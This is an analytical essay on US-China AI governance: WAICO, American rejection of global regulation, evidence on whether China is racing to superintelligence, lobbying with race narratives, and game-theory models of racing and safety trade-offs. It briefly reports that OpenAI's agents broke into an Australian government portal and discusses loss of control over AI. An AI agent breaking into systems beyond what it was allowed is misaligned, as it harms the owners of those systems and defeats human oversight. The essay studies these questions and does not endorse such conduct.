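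Xi made the case for WAICO in his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai the day after the signing. He said AI should be a symphony of international cooperation, not a solo performance by one country. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) adds that he asked for AI to stay under human control and opposed stretching the idea of national security or putting one country's security above that of others. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

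Most of this is an argument about access to technology. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reads the line about a solo performance as open criticism of American and European limits on exports of advanced chips. For a country with no AI industry, access may well be the most urgent question. But an order based on wider access would not limit what any member's laboratories could build. Only Xi's call for human control directly addresses such limits, and WAICO's functions, as RCC lists them, do not include inspecting powerful models.

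### Why Washington refuses

Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good". According to Daily Sabah, he has mainly justified his refusal by saying that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

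A global rule would also hold China back, so this argument is presumably based on the familiar fears that China would cheat or use the time to catch up.

The Trump administration gave another reason in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. On this view, a global regulator would not be neutral, and China might capture it.

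The administration mainly offers other countries American technology to buy. Under an executive order from the same month, groups of American companies can propose export packages that combine chips, models, security and applications, and federal agencies can support the sales with loans and guarantees. The buyer's government decides how to regulate the technology. Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on supply chains, adds some coordination among partners. A country that buys a package gets some of the world's best technology quickly, without waiting for 193 governments to reach an agreement, but it also comes to depend on a supplier whose government can change the terms of sale.

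National rules work best for harms that stay within one country, but AI's harms can cross borders. Daily Sabah notes that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal this year. No Australian law could have made the American company supervise its tests better beforehand. Trump told the APEC leaders that AI needed careful management, and he has agreed to discuss incidents with China. He seems to accept that some problems cross borders, but to prefer dealing with them through arrangements he can control.

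### Conviction or advantage

The power-based view explains both governments' behavior by their relative positions in AI. China is behind at the frontier, so it supports rules that would restrain the United States and institutions that would win it the support of other countries. The United States is ahead, so it refuses rules that might cause it to lose its lead.

There are good reasons to read China this way. WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai, its members include many countries that already look to Beijing for investment, and the Chinese government keeps the treaty. Xi's principles also fit China's needs closely. He objects when others stretch the idea of national security, but China has its own export controls, which Dawn counted among the pressures on world trade in 2025.

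The reading fits American behaviour less well. The United States was also ahead in AI in 2024, when it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on the technology. China co-sponsored that resolution, and a few months later the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries. The presidency then passed to Trump, who also began withdrawing from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office. He was not protecting a technological lead in either case, so his refusal on AI probably owes something to a general dislike of international authority.

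A supporter of the power-based view could answer that the 2024 resolutions were not binding, so supporting them required no commitments. That is true, but the scientific panel has no binding power either, which makes the American objection to it harder to explain. Officials may fear that the panel's advice will become rules, as has happened with earlier recommendations. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 as recommendations only. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports that by 2024 they had become a baseline endorsed by the G20 and a reference for national strategies.

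Speeches, new institutions and promises of restraint are weak evidence of a government's motives, because a calculating government would produce them too. Conduct can be stronger evidence. For example, an observer might think China's support for common rules is equally likely to be sincere or calculated. He might also guess that a sincere government would have a 40 percent chance of letting foreign experts test its most powerful models, and a calculating one a 10 percent chance. If China then allowed the tests, he should raise his estimate of its sincerity from 50 to 80 percent. Another speech by Xi that either kind of government would give should leave the estimate at 50 percent.

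Several other actions by China would also be evidence of its sincerity. It could accept voting rules that let other members outvote it, and then comply with a decision it had opposed. It could report accidents at Chinese laboratories to WAICO or the UN, or loosen its own export controls in line with Xi's principle. The strongest evidence would be China taking the lead in AI and still supporting rules that restrain the leader. China has no special control over the UN panel, but its support for the panel is weak evidence because the panel can only advise, so China gives up little by supporting it.

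A different test for the United States would be whether it would sign a treaty, proposed by other countries, that let the existing AI powers keep their most advanced models and barred everyone else from building them. It would be tempted to sign if it cared only about its lead, but would refuse if it objected to international authority as such. Trump's phrase "any form" suggests that he would refuse, though nobody has offered him such a treaty.

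For most other countries, the two powers' actions matter more than their motives. A standard that China promotes for selfish reasons may still make a medical AI system safer. Institutions can also outlast their founders' motives, as Keohane's theory would suggest, once members come to rely on the information they provide. But selfish support is less dependable because it may end when the country giving it no longer benefits.

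### The view from other countries

Turbov, of the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, thinks the quarrel between Washington and Beijing distracts people from an international order that is already forming. He and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents, spanning a decade, from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). They expected to find the world splitting into camps, but found that very different organisations had arrived at similar priorities, including accountability for automated decisions, data protection, help for workers, and uses of AI in health and climate policy.

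The organisations still differ over how to make AI decisions open to challenge. APEC's members rely on officials who must authorise the use of a system, ASEAN wants citizens told when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union asks for explanations that make sense in local terms. Turbov calls these approaches functionally equivalent because each lets people examine a decision and have it corrected. If governments accepted one another's methods on this basis, they could cooperate without first writing identical laws. A country could also buy both American and Chinese systems, provided both met the same purpose.

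The finding is encouraging, but it supports less than Turbov claims. Policy documents show what governments are willing to endorse, and almost everyone endorses accountability. He doesn't explain how the researchers decided that two documents agreed. He also argues that this agreement will last because the organisations reached it independently, yet his account of the OECD principles suggests that some of them copied. The United States and China also belong to several of the nine bodies, so the order was not built entirely without them.

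The shared priorities also omit most of what divides the two powers. Agreement on data protection does not limit an automated research programme in California or Hangzhou. Turbov's evidence therefore supports cooperation on everyday uses of AI more strongly than it supports cooperation on superintelligence.

He also argues that a government or organisation that hosts negotiations can shape the agenda and decide whose concerns come first, even if it has little technology of its own. ASEAN works with Washington on standards, engages with China's governance initiative and develops practical skills with India, without adopting any of their programmes. This combines hedging (keeping ties with both powers to avoid depending on either) with brokerage (gaining influence by bringing others together). South Korea is attempting something similar. It signed the American-led declaration on sensitive technologies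 in November 2026, a month after its ambassador became co-chair of the UN Dialogue.

Other governments have simpler reasons for joining. Pakistan's foreign ministry said it would use WAICO to narrow the gap in access to AI (Ijaz, 2026, *Pakistan joins new global AI body as founding member*). The head of the country's national AI centre hoped for closer collaboration with China.

In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) argues that countries can gain bargaining power from their role in AI supply chains. No country can make everything AI requires. The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that advanced chip factories need, and Germany and South Korea purify about 69 percent of the silicon that China uses. Liu advises such countries to stop trying to build a complete AI industry at home and to form small coalitions in which each member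 supplies something the others need. This would make it harder for the superpowers to bully any one member.

These bottlenecks give their owners power, but the owners are not always free to use it. The Netherlands restricted ASML's sales to China after years of American pressure. Using a bottleneck can also destroy it. When Japan limited exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, as Liu recounts, South Korea developed its own suppliers. A coalition of middle powers would also need to hold together while Washington and Beijing offered its members good reasons to leave.

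### Deals that leave everyone else out

Many governments fear that the United States and China will decide how AI is governed without them. Sheng calls such a bargain a "new Yalta", after the 1945 conference at which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union decided much of Europe's future without most Europeans. In Shenzhen, Trump announced a meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin to discuss "more opportunities for all three". Guterres told the Shanghai conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed to take part.

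There is some reason to fear that the proposed US-China deals would neglect other countries' interests. If American AI agents broke into another Australian website, a US-China hotline would not by itself alert the Australian government. A bargain over chip exports could leave India or Brazil paying more for computing power. The two governments might also agree to tolerate practices that harm only other countries.

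Two countries can usually agree faster than 193, and limits on the most dangerous AI systems would protect people everywhere. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a deal between two powers can expand to include other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union needed other countries to sign it, so they offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and promised that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament, a promise those powers have kept poorly.

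How much third countries could obtain this time depends on whether the two powers need them. An agreement that relied on counting advanced chips would probably need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which could ask for something in return. Togo controls no such bottleneck and has little to bargain with beyond its vote in the General Assembly and its place in WAICO.

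## Whether the two countries are racing to superintelligence

Most plans for dealing with China over AI depend on a guess about what its government wants. Aschenbrenner's case for an American sprint turned on what China would do once its leaders woke up to AGI, and a threat of sabotage has a purpose only if someone is trying to build superintelligence, or soon might. American officials usually say that the two countries are in an AI race. The phrase covers four different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

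- Companies compete with each other. Rival products, price cuts and the poaching of staff are enough to show this.
- The two states compete for economic advantage. Industrial plans, subsidies and trade restrictions would show it, provided that each government wants to do better than the other and not merely to grow richer.
- Their armed forces compete. The evidence would be weapons programmes, budgets and doctrine, along with signs that each side is reacting to the other.
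- Both states want superintelligence and want it first. This needs evidence that leaders in each capital think such a system is possible, have decided to build it, and have committed chips and money on a matching scale.

People easily move from the claim that China is racing the United States in AI to the claim that it is racing to build superintelligence. Suppose that in one week Alibaba releases a model that writes better software than Google's, a Chinese ministry subsidises factory robots, and the Chinese navy tests a swarm of drones. An American senator could truthfully say that China was racing the United States in AI. She would have no evidence that Xi Jinping wants to build superintelligence, but her listeners might well think she did.

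### Where the story came from

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper first circulated in 2025, Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the claim that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Amadori and colleagues quote the related argument that the real race to AGI is mostly among US-based companies.

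Ó hÉigeartaigh then worked with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which traces who told the story of an AI race and why. Liu gives much of this history in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan described AI as "a new focus of international competition", according to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), so Americans did not invent the idea that the two states are rivals. But the plan aimed for leadership in an industry and a technology, whereas Americans later described a race to build a single decisive machine.

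American companies soon began citing the rivalry to argue for policies that would benefit them. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had misused Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Firms that sold to the Pentagon asked it to spend more. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and Alex Karp, head of the defence contractor Palantir, said that either America or its adversaries would own the technology.

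The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In the same period Scale AI won a $249 million contract and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The companies profited while promoting the story of a race with China, but these figures don't show that the story won them the money, since the war in Ukraine also gave the Pentagon reasons to buy AI.

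Until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the race was mainly about business and weapons. According to Transformer, senior Biden officials then came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would dominate the others permanently. Some of the people who influenced them worked at research organisations with funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, so profit does not explain their views very well.

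Under Trump the meaning of the race changed again, and two White House advisers treated it as a competition for customers. David Sacks said that winning meant the world running on American technology rather than China's. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", though he said this before the advances of 2026 that led Amodei to call for a slowdown.

In January 2025, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later, he co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns both powers against a bid for superintelligence. These positions could be consistent if by "war" he meant competition over military and economic uses of AI rather than a race to build superintelligence.

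### The campaign against SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their assembly members. The Nation (2024) reported that opponents also warned that start-up founders could go to jail for innocent paperwork mistakes, and it accused some technology leaders of blatantly misleading the public about the bill.

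Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were, so it is hard to tell how much opponents' warnings about China mattered. But by giving those warnings, opponents could avoid having to show that safety testing would do much harm, because any delay sounded dangerous if the United States could lose everything by falling behind.

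Companies cite competition with China to support opposite policies. Anthropic cites the danger of a Chinese lead to support tighter chip controls, while Nvidia argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, finds that they use the same argument to resist antitrust and privacy rules. Because these warnings support policies the companies already wanted, they are poor evidence about what Beijing is doing.

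The critics have interests too, and Liu discloses some of them. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and also funds the journalism centre where Liu works. She was probably not writing to please the foundation, since it funded some of the research organisations she criticises and once gave OpenAI $30 million. But people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI often want regulation, which gives them a motive to doubt that there is a race, the most effective argument against regulation.

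### What China plans and what it spends

Liu finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, which the State Council issued in August 2025. The initiative aims to spread AI through industry, raise growth and cope with an ageing population. Its headline targets are for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

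The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. This is close to Ding's view of general-purpose technologies. It also fits with *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, which criticises Washington for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor", since the development of electricity had no finish line.

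In its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, China's government does undertake to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This wording is cautious compared with 2017, when the government set a date for world leadership in AI. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI that is useful in many industries, without implying a machine that equals humans. The term had already appeared in official documents by April 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to general AI.

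How the Chinese government allocates chips is better evidence of its intentions than documents, which can mislead. China has few advanced chips, so a leadership determined to reach AGI by the American method of training models with ever more compute would probably take chips from other users and concentrate them in one or two projects. Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to do this.

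The spending figures also suggest a smaller Chinese effort, although the comparisons are rough. Zhipu AI, a Chinese laboratory that says it is pursuing AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Zhipu is a small company, and Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, roughly $52 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Amadori and colleagues also note that the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan for AI, about $140 billion. By comparison, American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

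Low spending is also weaker evidence of what China wants than it appears, because American export controls might keep Chinese spending below that of American firms even if the Chinese government wanted superintelligence. Kyle Chan of Brookings attributes Chinese developers' focus on efficiency, adoption and robotics to constraints on the industry as well as government policy. Low spending would be stronger evidence if China could buy all the chips it wanted and still left the largest training runs to American companies.

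China's pursuit of chip self-reliance is similarly ambiguous, because it would need its own chips both to build superintelligence against American opposition and to keep its hospitals and car factories running if Washington cut off supplies. In its 2017 plan, five years before the October 2022 controls, China already blamed its weakness in AI on a lack of high-end chips. The controls then raised the cost of AI development, and Chinese firms adapted with more efficient models and better software, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire describes the result as two separate production systems, which he would judge by the number and quality of chips each can make.

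### Signs of a larger ambition

The clearest evidence of Chinese interest in AGI comes from the laboratories. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it, and Alibaba has named superintelligence as its goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors are right that a company's ambition does not show that the state shares it. But Chinese companies have less freedom than American ones to act independently of their government, which could adopt a company's project at any time. If Alibaba told Beijing that it was a year from superintelligence, officials would very likely take an interest.

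Liu also points out that Chinese scientists disagree about how to reach AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, thinks it requires a body that can act in the physical world. So does Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Their view helps explain why China has not focused only on larger models. But a country could also race to AGI through robotics, and the existence of Zhu's institute shows that the goal has institutional support in Beijing.

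Both countries are pursuing military AI. China's government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and American officials have cited China's ambitions when asking private companies to work with the military. Evidence about particular Chinese programmes is harder to judge. NTD's *The Hidden Front in the US–China AI Race* relays a claim from a report by Strider, an American intelligence firm, that China is well ahead of its targets for computing power. It also relays a claim of "significant involvement" by the Chinese military in building AI infrastructure. Neither source is neutral, since Strider sells this kind of research and NTD was founded by followers of Falun Gong, a movement that Beijing bans. Even if the claims are accurate, an army can use data centres for logistics, intelligence or guiding drones, none of which requires superintelligence.

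Secrecy would be stronger evidence of a race. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Chinese laboratories still publish research and release open-weight models, and Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. But Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. The instruction could have been meant to protect a secret crash programme, or to prevent another arrest like that of a Huawei executive in Canada, made at America's request in 2018.

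China's official language has changed a little. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, and the Five-Year Plan followed five months later. Yet when Xi spoke about advanced AI in 2026, he repeatedly asked for it to stay under human control. This at least suggests he takes the possibility of very powerful AI seriously, which a leader would have to do before seeking superintelligence or agreeing to limit it.

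The public evidence therefore suggests that Beijing had not decided to race for superintelligence by late 2026. It is much weaker evidence about the next few years. A secret or recent decision would leave few traces at first.

The evidence that the United States is racing to superintelligence is mixed. Leading American companies are clearly trying to build it, and *Against racing to AGI* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, like Amodei, has argued that democracies should reach AGI before authoritarian states. The government has been less consistent. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the next few months would decide who ruled the world probably would not let its rival buy chips that could help it catch up.

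### How the story could make itself true

In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, far fewer than the United States had feared. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built hundreds of its own, and by about the end of the decade it had the lead that Kennedy had warned of in 1960. Historians dispute how much the American build-up caused the Soviet one, since Soviet leaders also wanted to avoid another humiliation like the Cuban missile crisis.

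The security dilemma could produce the same result with AI. Suppose Chinese officials read at the start of the AI Action Plan that the United States is in a race for "global dominance", and conclude that staying out is too risky. They gather the country's chips into a national project and classify its research. American intelligence then discovers the project, and officials in Washington who had warned of a race say they were right.

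Some evidence suggests that the early steps are under way. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released the Action Plan. At one of the meetings there, a Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. American advocates of cooperation face similar pressure. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on regulating AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. In both countries, the people most likely to interrupt the cycle become easier to dismiss. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that Washington's winner-takes-all thinking also increases the risk of conflict, including over Taiwan.

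This evidence is suggestive but limited, and rhetoric may matter less than the critics think. Chinese leaders can watch what American laboratories build. If an American company came close to superintelligence, Beijing would have reason to respond even if no American politician had ever mentioned a race. Toning down the language would remove only the smaller cause of alarm.

Supporters of export controls could add that acting on the story of a race might also prevent one, because China cannot race without enough chips, however much it wants to. That would be correct if the controls worked well enough for long enough. If they only delayed China, they would strengthen its motive to compete without permanently removing its ability to do so.

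### Whether giving up regulation buys security

In Washington, people have most often used the idea of a race with China to argue against regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered, but did not pass, a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, does not dispute that there is a race, but he argues that deregulation would help a country win it only if three things were true: that a lead would last, that regulation slows companies down substantially, and that going faster without safeguards makes the country safer overall.

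He argues that a lead would not last because AI is software and spreads quickly, and he cites a gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. This objection is strong if the race is economic, since it makes little sense to abolish a permanent safeguard for an advantage that disappears within a year. It is weaker if the race is to superintelligence, where Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive.

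Abiri reports that companies find that good governance rules streamline their work, and that uncertainty about liability can paralyse them. He adds that environmental standards created Tesla and BYD rather than destroying the car industry. This example is only partly convincing, because although Tesla earned money by selling regulatory credits to carmakers that missed California's targets, BYD also had generous Chinese subsidies. A review that Abiri cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. This finding better supports the claim that rules do little harm to competitiveness than the claim that they speed up innovation.

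How much a safety rule shortens a company's lead depends heavily on the rule's design. Suppose an American company is eight months ahead of its Chinese rivals and a new law makes it test each model for a month before release. If its engineers can work on the next model during the tests, the lead falls to seven months and stays there, however many models follow. But if the law also forbids the company to use a new model for research until the tests are over, and the company relies on each model to build the next, the delays add up to four months after four generations. The rules that Andreessen Horowitz fought in California were closer to the first kind, while the speed limit that Amodei now wants is of the second kind and is meant to slow development.

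Abiri's main objection is that deregulation makes a country less safe even if it speeds up AI development. In the near term, he fears cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation. Somewhat later, models could guide a small group through making a biological weapon, and little would stop them without checks on synthetic DNA orders or tests of the models. In the long term, a country might deploy AGI that it could not control. These dangers do not depend on who is ahead, since a terrorist could use an American model to make a virus that kills Americans even if every Chinese laboratory had closed.

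Abiri's argument is persuasive about rules that address such dangers, but American companies have cited the race to oppose many other rules. A copyright exemption for training data may be unfair to writers, but it has no obvious bearing on bioweapons. Someone who accepts the argument could still think that some regulation slows companies down without improving security.

Deregulation becomes mutual when each country cites the other's looser rules as a reason to loosen its own. Sacks complained that Biden's executive order on AI had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". But China already regulated its own AI companies more tightly in some ways. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. Those rules are largely about political content and do little to prevent loss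 of control, so they are not a model for SB 1047. Still, they show that a country can impose delays on its AI companies and remain a serious competitor.

### Warnings from people who profit

A defender of the race story can accept nearly everything the critics say about lobbyists and still believe in the threat. A financial motive is a reason to give someone's warning less weight, but it doesn't make the warning false or justify ignoring the threat. Aschenbrenner's investment fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, but whether Chinese spies could steal American algorithms, as he warns, doesn't depend on what he earns from the warning.

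The reply works best when the evidence doesn't come from people who benefit. There is independent evidence of China's rivalry with the United States in industry and weapons, because the Chinese government has described both in its own documents. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* reports that earlier critics also accused Americans of exaggerating China's abilities. That complaint has become less convincing as Chinese models have improved. There is much less independent evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and more of the case depends on claims by people with a commercial interest.

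Officials can check such claims. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Chinese laboratories are far stronger now, so officials would need to investigate the same warning afresh if they heard it today.

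## When restraint serves a state's own interest

American officials have to plan for the chance that China will race for superintelligence, even if it has not decided to, and Chinese officials have the same worry about the United States. People who reason from power often conclude that both countries will race because it is too risky for either to stop while the other continues. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarises and disputes the popular form of this argument, which is that if we don't build superintelligence, they will, and that would be worse. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when the argument holds.

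### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and both spend longer in prison than if they had kept silent. If AI development is like this, a promise of restraint is worth little unless someone enforces it, because each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it knew the other would keep its own.

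The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who trusts his partner waits for the stag, because his share of it is worth more than a hare. If he expects his partner to go after a hare, he should do the same. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter would do better by changing his choice alone. States in this position need only enough confidence in each other to cooperate, which is much easier to build than a world government that could force them to.

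### An invented example

Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. The numbers are invented, and the American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | −5, 10 |
| United States races | 10, −5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 2.5, the average of 10 and −5. So far this is a prisoner's dilemma. By racing, the United States gets 10 instead of 4 if China holds back, and 2.5 instead of −5 if China races.

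Now add a disaster, such as loss of control over AI. It costs each country 100, whichever of them caused it, and replaces its other payoff. Its probability is r if both race, r/2 if only one does, and zero if neither does. If China holds back, an American decision to race is worth

10(1 − r/2) − 100(r/2) = 10 − 55r

which is more than the 4 from holding back as long as r is below 6/55, or about 0.109. If China races, racing is worth 2.5 − 102.5r to the United States and holding back is worth −5 − 47.5r. Racing is then better as long as r is below 7.5/55, or about 0.136. Three levels of risk show what this means for the United States:

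| Risk r if both race | If China holds back: hold back / race | If China races: hold back / race |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 4 / 7.3 | −7.4 / −2.6 |
| 12 percent | 4 / 3.4 | −10.7 / −9.8 |
| 20 percent | 4 / −1 | −14.5 / −18 |

If each reckless AI project has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster that hits everyone, the United States and China should each race whatever the other does. Both then get a payoff of −2.6, although both would get 4 if they held back. At 12 percent the game is a stag hunt, and the United States should do whatever it expects China to do. At 20 percent the United States should hold back even if China races, because a second reckless project would double the chance of disaster.

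In the example, the game is a stag hunt only if the probability of losing control of a superintelligence is between 0.109 and 0.136. Nobody can estimate that probability to within three percentage points, so officials who accepted every other number might still not know which game they were playing.

### The prize, the cost of losing and the other side's beliefs

If winning is worth 6 instead of 10, and evenly matched racers still expect the average of winning and losing, mutual restraint is stable once r passes about 4 percent. Above 10 percent, each country should hold back whatever the other does. If winning is worth 20, racing becomes more attractive, and each country should race whatever the other does until r reaches about 21 percent. Below 3 percent, both would prefer a race to mutual restraint, so they would have nothing to negotiate. Between 21 and 27 percent, each wants to race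 only if the other does not. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

Increasing the harm from losing raises only the upper boundary. If the prize is returned to 10 and the harm from losing goes from 5 to 20, the lower boundary stays at 0.109, because a country that expects its rival to hold back is no more tempted to race than before. The upper boundary rises from 0.136 to 0.273, because a country that expects its rival to race has more to fear from holding back. If losing is as bad as the disaster, racing is the best response to a rival that races at any risk short of certainty.

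This is roughly the view of someone who expects the winner to dominate the world forever. An adviser such as David Sacks, who measures winning by world market share, should see less to gain or lose. The two could agree exactly about the danger of losing control and still give a president opposite advice.

Whether restraint serves a state's own interest also depends on who suffers from a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of an AI race, only the developer that ignores safety suffers from the resulting setback. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three bands as the invented example, but at far higher levels of risk. When players must choose once and for all between safe and unsafe development, mutual safety becomes stable only when the risk reaches about 52 percent, and mutual recklessness stays stable up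 to about 92 percent. The thresholds are higher mainly because a disaster in this model wipes out only the reckless player's own winnings, whereas in the invented example it causes a loss ten times the size of the prize and harms the innocent country too.

Confidence in the rival matters most in the stag hunt. At a risk of 12 percent, the United States gains 0.6 by holding back if China does too, but loses 0.9 if China races. It should therefore hold back only if it thinks China is at least 60 percent likely to do the same. If the harm from losing is 20 instead of 5, the required confidence rises to 93 percent.

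Now suppose both governments put the risk at 12 percent, but officials in Washington believe their Chinese counterparts put it at 5 percent. They would expect China to race regardless, so they would race too. If officials in Beijing made the same mistake about Washington, the two countries would race even though they agreed about the danger and both wanted to avoid it.

Much of the disagreement between the power-based and cooperative views is therefore about r, the size of the prize, and what each government believes the other believes. Talks can help the governments understand each other's beliefs, though speeches alone are weak evidence of what a government will do.

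### Trading safety for speed

Countries that race can do so more or less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

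Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If it cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more than letting an equally careful rival win, so the cut gains it εes/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has made disaster likelier by ε, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en)

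or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Halving the enmity brings both teams to full safety. Adding three more bitter enemies raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent. The formula gives some support to offers to share the benefits of AI, since a country that expects a decent share after losing has less reason to cut corners.

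Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that knowing more about the teams' capabilities could make a race more dangerous. With two bitter enemies and μ = 2, the chance of disaster in their model is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and about 42 percent if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. When enmity is low, though, knowing each other's capabilities can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

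This model gives a disaster the same value as defeat by a bitter enemy, so it cannot represent a government that would rather lose to its rival than see humanity die out. In the model, the team with the highest score also always wins.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the second assumption by adding luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' capabilities after subtracting what they spend on safety, the first state wins with probability

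1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of half a unit, the leader wins 62 percent of the time if m is 1 and more than 99 percent of the time if m is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety buys a larger chance of victory.

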